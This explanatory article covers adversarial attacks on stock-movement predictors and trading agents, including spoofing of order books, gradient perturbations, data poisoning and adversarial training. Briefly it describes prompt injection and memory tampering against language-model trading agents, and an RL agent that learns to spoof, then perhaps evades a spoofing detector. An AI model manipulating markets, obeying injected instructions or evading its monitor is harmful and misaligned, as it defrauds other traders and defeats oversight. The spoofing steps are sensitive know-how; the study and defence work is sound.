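# Adversarial attacks and defences in financial machine learning: stock-movement predictors and trading agents

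## How trading models read the market and what an attacker can change

Trading firms use machine-learning models to forecast share prices and, increasingly, to place trades. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its data or its working parts, chosen to make it forecast or trade wrongly. Most of the mathematics comes from research on image recognition, but markets differ from photographs in how an attacker can change the data. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, point out that every trader on an exchange receives the same market data and that anyone can alter those data by placing an order, so an attacker does not need to break into a system. However, the attacker's orders tie up money, other traders react to them, and somebody may accept them.

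### The order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each share: the list of unfilled buy and sell orders, with the number of shares at each price. A limit order states the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the book until another trader takes it or the owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the best price on the other side. Here is a small book:

| Shares to buy | Buy price | Sell price | Shares for sale |
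|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100.00 | 100.50 | 200 |
| 400 | 99.50 | 101.00 | 500 |
| 900 | 99.00 | 101.50 | 700 |

The two prices in the top row come from an example in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018); the other figures are illustrative. The best bid is the highest buying price, 100.00, and the best ask is the lowest selling price, 100.50. The spread is the gap between them, 0.50. The mid-price, which most studies treat as the price, is halfway between them, at 100.25. If traders buy all 200 shares offered at 100.50, or the sellers withdraw them, the best ask becomes 101.00 and the mid-price rises to 100.50.

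The book also contains a hint about which way the price will go. With n_b shares waiting at the best bid and n_a at the best ask, the queue imbalance is

I = (n_b − n_a) / (n_b + n_a) = (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5.

The imbalance runs from −1 (all sellers) to 1 (all buyers). A queue of 200 shares for sale will probably run out before a queue of 600 to buy, so a positive imbalance favours a price rise. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested this on ten Nasdaq shares over the whole of 2014. They used a logistic regression, which turns the imbalance into a probability that the next mid-price move is upwards. On data not used for fitting, it classified the direction about 50 to 60 per cent better than a model with no information for shares under $50, and about 10 to 30 per cent better for shares above $100, where the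 one-cent minimum price step is tiny relative to the price.

Now suppose a trader adds 400 shares to the sell queue at 100.50. The imbalance falls from 0.5 to zero without a trade. If the trader intends to cancel the order, this is spoofing, which the United States banned in 2010. The spoofer risks somebody buying the shares before the order is cancelled. Exchanges usually fill the oldest order at a price first, and *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that an order is more likely to trade the closer it is to the best price and to the front of its queue. Orders deeper in the book are therefore safer for the spoofer, but they can mislead only a model whose inputs include those levels.

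Many models take in order-book data. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (Prata, Masi and colleagues, 2023) compares fifteen predictors that use ten price levels on each side of the book. With a price and a volume at each level, a snapshot contains forty numbers. Several of the models take a hundred snapshots at a time, or 4,000 inputs for one forecast.

### Forecasting up or down

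The simplest version of the task is to predict whether a share will close higher tomorrow than today. Xu and Cohen, in *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices*, built a widely used dataset for this from 88 US shares in 2014 and 2015, with five days of prices and tweets as the input. They labelled a day a rise if the closing price gained more than 0.55 per cent and a fall if it lost at least 0.5 per cent, and dropped everything in between, almost 39 per cent of the cases. Traders cannot drop the quiet days in advance, so predicting movements in this dataset is somewhat easier than predicting them in the market.

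Order-book models usually have a third class, "stable", alongside "up" and "down". Prata and colleagues label a movement "up" if the average mid-price over the next k steps exceeds the current mid-price by a fixed percentage, "down" if it falls below it by the same percentage, and "stable" otherwise. If the three classes are equally common, random guessing is right about 33 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two classes.

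Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. It flatters a lazy model: if 60 days in 100 are rises, a model that always forecasts a rise scores 60 per cent. Researchers therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With TP and TN for correctly forecast rises and falls, FP for falls forecast as rises and FN for rises forecast as falls,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

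The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect model, about 0 for random guessing, and −1 for a model that is always wrong. A model that correctly predicts 29 of 50 rises and 29 of 50 falls has an accuracy of 58 per cent and an MCC of (841 − 441) / 2,500 = 0.16.

Xu and Cohen's best model, StockNet, reached 58.23 per cent accuracy with an MCC of 0.081, while random guessing reached 50.89 per cent. On a test set with equal numbers of rises and falls, that accuracy would give an MCC of at least 0.16, so one direction was probably more common in the test months, and some of the accuracy may come from predicting it more often.

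Xu and Cohen report that researchers in the field generally regard 56 per cent accuracy as satisfying. Even a smaller edge over chance can become valuable over many bets. Suppose a trader wins or loses one unit on each forecast and is right 53 per cent of the time. The expected gain is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 units per bet. Over 100 independent bets, that is 6 units with a standard deviation of about 10, so luck largely decides the outcome. Over 10,000 bets, it is 600 units with a standard deviation of about 100, so luck hardly matters. Real bets are neither independent nor equal in size, but the same principle explains why, according to Gould and Bonart, financial institutions spend vast sums to improve forecasts by a fraction of a percentage point.

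Small attacks deserve attention because a trading model's edge can be small. If each correct bet gains 0.1 per cent of the sum traded and each wrong bet loses the same amount, a model with 53 per cent accuracy gains an average of 0.006 per cent per bet. An attacker who cuts its accuracy to 50 per cent removes that gain entirely. Even without an attack, a fee of 0.01 per cent per bet would make the strategy lose money.

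### From forecast to order

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a chain in which information leads to a forecast, the forecast to a desired holding, the holding to an order, and the order to a completed trade, or "fill". The net return is the return on the shares actually held, minus fees, the spread, the market impact of the trader's own orders, the cost of delay, financing and any charges specific to the trading venue. A model can therefore forecast better and still lose money at a later step.

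In a conventional trading system, programmers write the rules that turn forecasts into orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe rules of this kind that use thresholds. With such rules, the accuracy a model loses under attack is a poor guide to the money the trader loses. If a system buys only when the forecast probability of a rise exceeds 0.60, a perturbation that lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a correct forecast into an error but changes no trade. One that lowers it from 0.61 to 0.59 cancels an order without affecting accuracy.

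Reinforcement learning replaces some or all of the hand-written rules. The program tries actions in a simulated market, receives a reward such as profit after costs, and learns a policy that maps the current situation to an action. *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution* (2023) keeps a separate price signal and trains a policy to turn it into limit orders. Other agents choose trades directly from market data, without an explicit forecast. The situation usually includes the agent's own holdings, so misleading the agent into one trade can alter its later decisions.

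Trading agents built on large language models combine varied market inputs with the model's reasoning to produce trades and written rationales, according to the definition in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which assessed fifteen of them. *TradeTrap* (2025) divides such an agent into four components: one gathers prices and news, one forms a strategy, one keeps the ledger of positions and orders, and one carries out trades through external tools. Because these components communicate largely in text, an attacker can change much more than a column of prices.

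### Small changes that flip a forecast

Let x be the model's input, y the correct label, θ the model's weights and L(θ, x, y) the loss, a number that grows as the forecast gets worse. An adversarial perturbation δ is the change of bounded size that increases the loss most:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε keeps the change small. For a neural network this problem has no exact formula, but for small changes the loss is nearly a straight line:

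L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If ‖δ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, the product g·δ is largest when δ points along g and uses the whole allowance:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖.

The perturbation δ is the step size ε times the normalised gradient, g/‖g‖. *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this form in a stock predictor. If the bound applies to each input separately, the perturbation is instead δ = ε sign(g), which moves every input by the full ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced that version for images.

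Suppose a linear predictor computes the score 0.6 × (queue imbalance) + 0.8 × (recent price change, on a standard scale) and forecasts a rise when the score is positive. In the book above, the imbalance is 0.5. If the recent price change is −0.3, the score is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the predictor forecasts a rise. Suppose this forecast is correct. The loss then increases in the direction opposite to the weights (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1, so the worst perturbation with ε = 0.1 is −0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08). This changes the inputs to 0.44 and −0.38 and the score to 0.264 − 0.304 = −0.04, so the predictor now forecasts a fall.

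If the recent price change had been +0.5, the original score would have been 0.70, and the worst perturbation of the same size would have lowered it only to 0.60. In general, a perturbation of length ε can shift a linear score by at most ε times the length of the weight vector, so a forecast can flip only if its score is within that distance of zero.

An attacker can't set the imbalance directly, but can lower it from 0.5 to 0.44 by adding about 33 shares to the sell side. Changing the recent price takes actual trades or access to the data feed. An attacker who can change only the sell queue must push the imbalance just below 0.40 to flip the forecast, which takes 58 extra shares. That is still very few, because the score was already so close to zero.

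Stock forecasts tend to have low confidence. A calibrated model that is right 56 per cent of the time assigns an average probability of only 56 per cent to the direction it picks. Low confidence does not prove that such models are fragile. In a linear model, an input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, and a model of a weak signal may have small weights as well as small scores.

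The number of inputs also affects how far an attacker can move a model's score. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that when an attacker can change each of n inputs by ε, a linear score with average absolute weight m can shift by up to ε × m × n. If an order-book window has 4,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01 in size and ε is also 0.01, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 0.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.006. A model can therefore tolerate the noise of ordinary trading and still fail when all the changes push the score in the same direction. In a real order book, though, the 4,000 inputs can't change independently, because one order stays visible across successive snapshots.

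### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it what is now the standard form:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of { maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked examples. In practice, the training algorithm perturbs each example in a batch to raise the loss under the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch, and repeats with fresh perturbations. Approximating the inner maximum with one gradient step requires the least computation. Mądry and colleagues preferred many small steps, returning the perturbation to S whenever a step left it, a method called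 projected gradient descent.

Training with random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on images of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarial examples. Adding random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes during training left the error at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

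The protection covers only changes in S, and even there it can be partial. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs classified only 46 per cent correctly under their strongest attack. For photographs, S contains changes too slight for a person to notice. That test is of little use in a market, where a large order may be normal and even a tiny edit to a closing price may be impossible. A sensible S for order-book attacks would contain whole numbers of shares that an attacker can afford, and Goldblum and colleagues limit their attacks by the capital needed to place the orders. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, adds other limits, such as the accounting identities that a falsified company report must still satisfy.

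### Where an attacker can get in

Orders are the most publicly accessible way to change a model's input. Any trader with an account and enough capital can place them, and they alter the data that every model following the order book receives. The attacker pays fees, ties up capital, and risks unwanted trades.

The price feed is the stream of numbers that travels from the exchange to the model. An attacker who alters it leaves the market unchanged and deceives only the systems that receive the altered copy. The attacker spends nothing on trades but needs control of a data supplier, a network connection or the firm's own software, which few outsiders have. A study that directly perturbs past prices assumes this kind of access, even if the assumption is unstated.

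Almost anyone can write text that reaches a model such as StockNet, which takes in tweets. A message from a trusted source can carry far more weight than one from a stranger. In 2013, share prices briefly dropped after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Some manipulations are invisible to human readers, such as the attacks Zeng and colleagues describe, which replace letters in financial news with look-alike characters.

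Finally, an attacker can target the system's own components. *TradeTrap* lists attacks on each part of a language-model agent, including hijacking its data tools, injecting instructions that the model follows as if its operator had written them, and tampering with its memory or its record of what it owns. Some of these attacks need access to the firm's machines, but others arrive through a web page or news item that the agent retrieves.

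Most attacks in this field target a model after it has been trained, but an attacker can also poison its training data. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Gallagher and co-workers, who ranked training examples by the profit they would have earned and swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable ones. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels increased trading losses by more than 130 per cent.

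What the attacker knows matters as much as the point of entry. The gradient formula above requires full access to the model's design and weights, which trading firms guard closely. In a transfer attack, an outsider instead trains a substitute model on public market data, computes an attack on it and hopes that the attack also works on the real target. Between these extremes, an attacker can submit inputs to the target model and observe its outputs, but private trading models seldom allow this.

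Unlike someone altering a photograph, an attacker in a market must act before the rest of the data arrive. Goldblum and colleagues note that an attack computed on a full minute of order-book data uses data from the end of the minute to choose orders at its beginning. A universal perturbation, computed in advance to work on many different inputs, avoids this problem but loses some strength because it cannot adapt to the particular minute.

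### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers on trading models use the word "robust" for different properties. In security research, it means that a model's output stays correct under deliberate changes of a stated kind. Robustness is less of an achievement if the model predicted poorly before any attack. For example, no attack can change the output of a program that always forecasts a rise, but its forecasts are useless anyway.

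Elsewhere, "robustness" means that a model stays accurate when market conditions change. *StochLOB* (Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) trains an order-book predictor with random noise that imitates sudden bursts of trading, then tests it on the most turbulent tenth of market periods. The predictor was more stable in several of these tests, but no attacker chose the noise, so the tests don't directly measure robustness to adversarial perturbations. Prata and colleagues use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean that a model reproduces its published score on the original dataset, and call performance on new data "generalizability". Their best model had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 82.6 per cent on the original Finnish data from 2010 and about 60 per cent on Nasdaq data from 2021 and 2022. Even without an adversary, all fifteen models scored between 48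 and 61 per cent on the newer data.

Finally, "robust" can mean still profitable after trading costs. *TradingMoE* (2026) reran a backtest, a replay of a strategy on historical data, with rising trading costs. Two strong competitors stopped making money at a cost of about 0.13 to 0.14 per cent per trade, and the paper's own model at about 0.28 per cent. Prata and colleagues ran a trading simulation on their 2021 data and concluded that profit was "far from guaranteed". Zhu and Cai, reviewing public research up to August 2026, found no general AI method with a demonstrated, lasting profit after costs across different market conditions. Many published predictors may therefore have no profit for an attack to destroy, so a study that measures an attack's effect in lost money needs to show first that the unattacked model was profitable.

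## 2015 to 2025: Simulated spoofing of traders that learn from the order book

A spoofer places a large order, waits for other traders to react, and cancels before anybody trades against it. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, illustrate this with the following book, in which the 200 shares at 101.00 are the spoof order:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 |
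| Sell | 101.10 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 |
| Buy | 101.00 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 |

Suppose the spoofer owns some shares and wants to sell a few for more than the best bid of 101.01. The attack has four steps:

1. The spoofer offers a few shares at 101.04. This order is genuine and forms part of the 20 shares at that price.
2. The spoofer places the order for 200 shares at 101.00, one tick (the minimum price step) below the best bid. Anyone selling into the book must first trade with the 3 shares at 101.01, which gives the spoofer a moment to cancel.
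3. Traders who add up the book now count 232 shares wanted and 47 offered. Without the spoof order they would count 32 and 47. Some conclude that the price will rise and buy at up to 101.04.
4. Once the genuine order has traded, the spoofer cancels the 200 shares.

The spoof order moves the imbalance over these four price levels on each side from −0.19 to 0.66. The imbalance at the best prices stays at −0.45, so a predictor that reads only those prices would not change its forecast. Spoofing can be very quick. In a case that the UK Financial Conduct Authority published in 2013, a trader allegedly used large sell orders to buy cheaply, then switched to large buy orders and sold at a higher price, all within 0.6 seconds.

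### A ban that depends on intent

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 outlawed spoofing by amending the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures markets. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) quotes the statute's definition of spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Intent is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that traders cancel 95 per cent of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the median order lasts less than a second.

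The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the ban, filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. Its guidance excludes merely reckless trading from the offence. Byrd infers that a trading program which learns to spoof without its owner's knowledge may not break the law.

### Spoofing as a planning problem

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard asked when spoofing is a trader's best choice. They modelled the trader's decisions as a Markov decision process, the framework behind reinforcement learning, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to another situation, and the reward. Their trader holds two futures contracts in a rising market and wants more of both. Each possible portfolio is a cell on a small grid, and a trade moves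 the trader to a neighbouring cell. A blocked cell represents a contract that nobody will currently sell. The trader can't get past the block with honest orders but can move it with a spoof order.

Most moves carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the target portfolio earned a reward of 1. The researchers specified every probability and reward in advance, so they could calculate the best policy without trial and error. Spoofing was among the best actions in most cells, often tied with honest trading. From one cell, a spoofer reached the target in two steps and an honest trader in four. When the researchers raised the penalty for every manipulative action to 4.53, as a fine would, spoofing disappeared from the best policy. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. It remained a best action in some cells even when it moved the block only one time in ten.

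In this model, the trader is fined for every manipulative act. If regulators caught one spoof in ten, they would need a fine about ten times as large to deter a trader who cares only about average profit. The grid also contains no other traders, so the model assumes that spoofing works and can't show which traders it would deceive. The paper's simulation on past values of two US share indexes has the same limitation, because historical prices can't react to a fake order and the researchers had to supply the reaction. In that simulation, spoofing earned 7.68 per cent over 92-day periods and honest trading earned 6.85 per cent.

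### A market with traders who can be misled

Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market in which other traders do react. The results below come from the 2021 article, which extends their model.

The market trades one security, whose underlying value r changes at each of 10,000 time steps:

r_t = max{0, κ r̄ + (1 − κ) r_{t−1} + u_t}.

Here r̄ = 100,000 is the long-run average, u_t is a random shock, and κ = 0.05 pulls the value 5 per cent of the way back to the average at each step. At that rate, half of any deviation disappears in about 14 steps.

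The simulated market has either 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each arriving at random about once every 200 steps. On arrival, a trader receives a noisy reading of the current value, withdraws any old order and places a new one for a single unit, with buying and selling equally likely. Traders have private reasons to hold more or less of the security, so a trade can benefit both sides. Wang and colleagues measure welfare by total surplus, the traders' cash plus what their final holdings are worth to them.

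The traders use two kinds of strategy. A zero-intelligence trader estimates the security's final value, adds its private value, and demands a random profit on top. It accepts the best available price if that gives it enough of the profit, but otherwise ignores the book. A heuristic-belief learner uses recent orders to estimate the chance that an order at each price will fill. For a buyer considering price P, the estimate is

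f(P) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG).

TBL is the number of recent buy orders at P or lower that traded, AL is the number of sell orders at P or lower, and RBG is the number of rejected buy orders at P or higher. The learner picks the price P that maximises its expected gain, (valuation − P) × f(P).

Suppose a learner values the security at 110. At a price of 100, it counts five encouraging orders and one rejection, so f = 5/6 and the expected gain is 10 × 0.83 = 8.3. At 102, it counts nine encouraging orders and no rejections, so f = 1 and the expected gain is 8 × 1 = 8. The learner therefore bids 100. A spoofer then places an order to buy 200 units at 101. An order that has waited only briefly counts as a partial rejection, so after a tenth of the full waiting period these units count as 20 rejected bids. At 100, f falls to 5/26 and the expected gain to 1.9. The spoof order is below 102,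 so the expected gain there stays at 8, and the learner bids 102 instead.

The simulated spoofer arrives at step 1,000 and keeps an order for 200 units one tick behind the best bid, moving it whenever the best bid changes. Genuine orders on one side of the book total an average of 12 units with 28 traders and 30 units with 65, so the spoof order is about 17 or 7 times as large. The model assumes that the spoofer reacts instantly, and the other traders deal in single units, so the spoof order never fills. The spoofer also pays no fees or fines and needs no capital. But it follows a fixed rule, whereas later attacks on neural predictors compute the most damaging order.

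### Would traders still read the book?

Spoofing has no effect if no trader reads the order book, so Wang and colleagues had to find out which strategies traders would choose. They used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which builds a game from simulation results. Traders could choose from eleven strategies: seven zero-intelligence versions with different profit demands, and four belief-learning versions that remember between two and eight recent trades. For each of many assignments of strategies to traders, the researchers ran thousands of simulations and recorded each strategy's average payoff. They then searched these payoffs for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of strategies in which no trader can gain by switching alone. If a strategy outside the mixture earned more, they added it and searched again.

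There are far too many ways to assign eleven strategies to 65 traders, so the researchers approximate the game with one trader facing four groups of 16. The equilibria are therefore approximate, and they might not hold if traders could use a strategy outside the eleven.

Without a spoofer, belief learners made up 32 to 95 per cent of the population in every equilibrium with 65 traders. With 28 traders, they disappeared when shocks were large and the traders' own information was fairly good. Learning from the order book usually raised the market's total surplus. With 28 traders, small shocks and accurate information, surplus reached about 99 per cent of the theoretical maximum, compared with 92 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed the option of belief learning. The exceptions were two markets with 65 traders and very noisy information, where zero-intelligence traders alone achieved slightly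 more surplus. Transaction prices also tracked the estimated value more closely when learners were present.

The researchers then added a spoofer while keeping everyone else's strategy fixed. They compared pairs of runs with identical arrivals, valuations and shocks, so any difference came from the spoof orders. Spoofing raised prices in all the markets, but by at most a few tens of ticks on a price near 100,000. With 28 traders, the belief learners together lost an average of 184 units of surplus, about 1 per cent of the market's total. The zero-intelligence traders gained 19 because they could sell to learners who overpaid. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40.

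Spoofing added little to the spoofer's profit. In a separate test, the spoofer bought one unit below the long-run average price, spoofed for 1,000 steps and sold the unit above the average. With 28 traders, it earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing. The trades made money without spoofing because prices tend to return to the average. With 65 traders, spoofing raised the profit from 46.3 to 50.5. Selling more units to earn more would push the price back down.

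Finally, the traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer. The table gives results for four markets with 65 traders. A range or an "or" means the researchers found several equilibria.

| Market | Learners, no spoofing | Learners, spoofing | Surplus, no spoofing | Surplus, spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, little noise | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
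| Large shocks, little noise | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| Small shocks, heavy noise | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |

In most markets, some traders kept learning from the order book because it was still profitable, so the spoofer still had traders to mislead. But in one equilibrium of the market with large shocks and little noise, all traders stopped learning from the book and surplus fell by about 7 per cent, far more than misled learners lost in any other market in the table.

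### Three remedies and their costs

An exchange could hide the innermost price levels on both sides of the book, a measure Wang and colleagues call cloaking. This would hide a spoof order placed just behind the best bid. The spoofer would have to place a visible order further from the price, where it has less influence, and could no longer see how many genuine orders protect it from being filled.

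The simulations had 64 ordinary traders and a manipulator who could choose whether to spoof. With small shocks and heavy noise, the ordinary traders' surplus with an open book was about 42,230 without spoofing and 41,790 with it. Hiding one level of the book removed the incentive to spoof and produced a surplus of about 41,950. The lost information kept surplus about 280 units below its level with an open book and no spoofing, so hiding the level recovered only about 150 of the 430 units lost to spoofing, a gain not far above the sampling error. With large shocks, hiding one level left traders worse off than they were with an open book and a spoofer. Hiding four levels left no belief learners in the market and reduced surplus to about 39,700.

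A spoofer can respond to cloaking by placing single-unit bids at rising prices until one reveals a hidden bid. The spoofer usually needed several attempts per time step to benefit, sometimes as many as 19, and each attempt risked an unwanted purchase. In one equilibrium, however, a single attempt was enough, so the article's conclusion that spoofers can't circumvent cloaking is too strong.

Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring one price level when they estimate their chances. With medium shocks and noise, ignoring the best prices reduced a learner's payoff from 655 to 645, but ignoring the second level had no measurable effect. A spoof order one tick behind the best bid normally sits on that second level, so ignoring the level removed nearly all the price distortion. The spoofer can move one level deeper, but this cut its spoofing gain against ordinary learners from 61 units to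 17. When all traders could choose which level to ignore, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their surplus. However, the spoofer followed a fixed rule in those games, so they don't show what happens when both sides keep adapting.

The remaining remedy adjusts the price the learner has chosen. The trader raises each bid, or lowers each offer, by a random amount of up to 10, 20, 40 or 80 ticks. This slightly reduces the profit on each trade, but it corrects a general weakness of the strategy, which optimises the current order and ignores the fact that trading quickly leaves time for more trades. With small shocks and heavy noise, the adjustment raised surplus by about 500 units, more than the 400 or so lost to spoofing. Spoof orders still misled the traders, although the price distortion faded sooner. Combining the price adjustment with ignoring the second level worked best. Surplus was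 higher, and it was roughly the same with and without a spoofer.

### Programs that discover spoofing

Byrd tested whether a trading agent whose only goal was profit would learn to spoof without being instructed to. The simulated market contained 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who bought below their own valuation and sold above it, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from order-book imbalance. The agent used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. It could buy, sell, place bids just below the market price and cancel those bids.

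An agent that couldn't cancel orders earned an average of $405 per simulated day. One that could cancel, and placed bids of 2,500 shares, earned $61,764, mostly at the expense of the imbalance traders. To check whether this was spoofing, Byrd scored the agent's behaviour with a neural network trained on 2.6 million sequences of 20 order actions, about 3 per cent of them from a hand-written spoofer. The score runs from 0 for honest trading to 1 for spoofing, and the agent averaged 0.755.

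Byrd then used this detector during training. In one version, the reward r for a profitable sale becomes r × (1 − s), where s is the detector's score, so a sale that follows obvious spoofing earns almost nothing. In another, the agent checks each possible action before trading and becomes less likely to choose those that would raise the score. The results were as follows:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's daily profit | Average result of an imbalance trader |
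|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Checked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents remain profitable without learning to spoof, but the last column gives reason for doubt. The imbalance traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they did against the agent that couldn't cancel, and the guided agents earned about fifty times as much as that agent. The guided agents may have learned a manipulative pattern that the detector misses, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only suppress behaviour the detector catches. The simulation also gives the agent a huge speed advantage, since its messages reach the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while those of the fastest imbalance trader take at least 21 millionths.

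### Why liquid markets are harder to spoof

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues tested how liquidity affects spoofing by adding a market maker to a version of the Wang and Wellman model. The market maker places a ladder of buy and sell orders around the security's estimated value. They varied the gap between the buy and sell orders and the distance between the rungs to create nine markets, each with 12 zero-intelligence traders and 12 belief learners.

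They compared three spoofers that all placed the same 200-unit order one tick behind the best bid but priced their genuine sell orders differently. One always asked one tick more than the estimated value, one used the best fixed markup found by a search, and one learned its markup by reinforcement learning. The two optimised spoofers earned far more than the simple one in illiquid markets and did more damage to the belief learners. The best fixed markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid.

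Gu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The market maker's low-priced sell orders increase AL in the belief formula, so low bids again look likely to fill and learners have less reason to overpay. The market maker also competes with the spoofer, because misled traders who raise their bids buy from the market maker first unless the spoofer asks for less.

Unlike the 2021 spoofer, this one doesn't react instantly, so its fake orders sometimes fill. A version that updated its orders on average every 50 steps earned 34.5 per cent more in the most liquid market than one that updated about every 167 steps, but only 12.6 per cent more in the least liquid. The model strongly favours a protective effect of liquidity by assuming that the market maker knows the security's current value and sets its prices without reading the book, so a spoofer can't mislead it. A real market maker who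 forecasts prices from the order book could be a victim, and might also stop trading in turbulent conditions.

### Looking for spoofing in real order books

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated how often real orders could have worked as spoofs. They trained a small neural network on a million bitcoin and ether orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in December 2022. The network uses the size, age and distance from the market price of recent orders to predict the range of likely price movements over the next second.

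The researchers then imagined that each new order came from a spoofer with a genuine $100 order on the other side of the book. They compared the expected cost of the genuine trade with and without the new order, including the loss if the new order filled. An order close to the market price moves the forecast more but is more likely to fill. If the new order lowered the expected cost, they labelled it suspicious.

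Traders placed 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500 between 4 and 7 December 2024, and about 31 per cent of them met this test, compared with 7 per cent of orders of all sizes. The large suspicious orders averaged $25,291, compared with $15,980 for other large orders, and almost none were at the best price. The price then moved an average of 0.0015 per cent in the direction that would help a spoofer, three times as far as after other large orders.

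The 31 per cent figure may include honest orders, such as those of a market maker who places large orders at several prices. The data contain no trader identities, so Fabre and Challet couldn't check whether the person who placed a large order also had a genuine order on the other side or intended to cancel the large one. The calculation also assumes that an order fills completely or not at all, and it applies a network trained on 2022 data to a market two years later.

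Detectors face the same problem of anonymity. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, inserted artificial spoofing into one day of Nasdaq data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Spoofing spread over several price levels was harder to detect than spoofing at a single level. On the multilevel kind, the system with the highest overall accuracy caught 95 per cent of cases, but about 60 per cent of its alarms were false. Byrd's detector raised almost no false alarms, partly because it faced only known simulated strategies and partly because it received each trader's orders as a separate sequence. Public market data don't show which orders come from the same trader, so exchanges and brokers, who know their customers' accounts, are much better placed to recognise a spoofer than the spoofer's targets are.

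## 2018 to 2025: Adversarial training to make stock predictions more accurate

Adversarial training was first used in stock prediction to improve forecasts on ordinary data, not to defend against attackers. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on past prices and found that its loss fell steadily on the training data but only fluctuated around its starting value on later data. Stronger penalties on large weights, a common remedy for a model that memorises its training data, didn't help. They attributed the problem to randomness in the inputs. A share might have closed at many other prices, so a model that treats the recorded price as exact can learn patterns that arose by chance. A good model should usually make the same forecast if the price is slightly different. They therefore added perturbed examples to the training and called the resulting predictor Adv-ALSTM.

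### The attentive LSTM

The model takes 11 numbers per stock per day. Three compare the opening, highest and lowest prices with the close, two give the change in the close since the previous day (with and without adjustment for events such as share splits), and six compare the close with its averages over the last 5 to 30 days. The forecast then takes five steps:

1. A small layer converts each day's 11 numbers into a vector.
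2. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates an internal memory day by day, turns these vectors into hidden vectors h₁ to h_T, one for each of the T days in the window.
3. An attention layer gives each day a weight and forms the weighted average a of the hidden vectors. The weights sum to 1.
4. The model joins this average to the last day's hidden vector to form e = [a, h_T].
5. A linear output layer computes the score ŷ = w·e + b. A positive score is a forecast of a rise.

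With the label y equal to 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, training uses the hinge loss:

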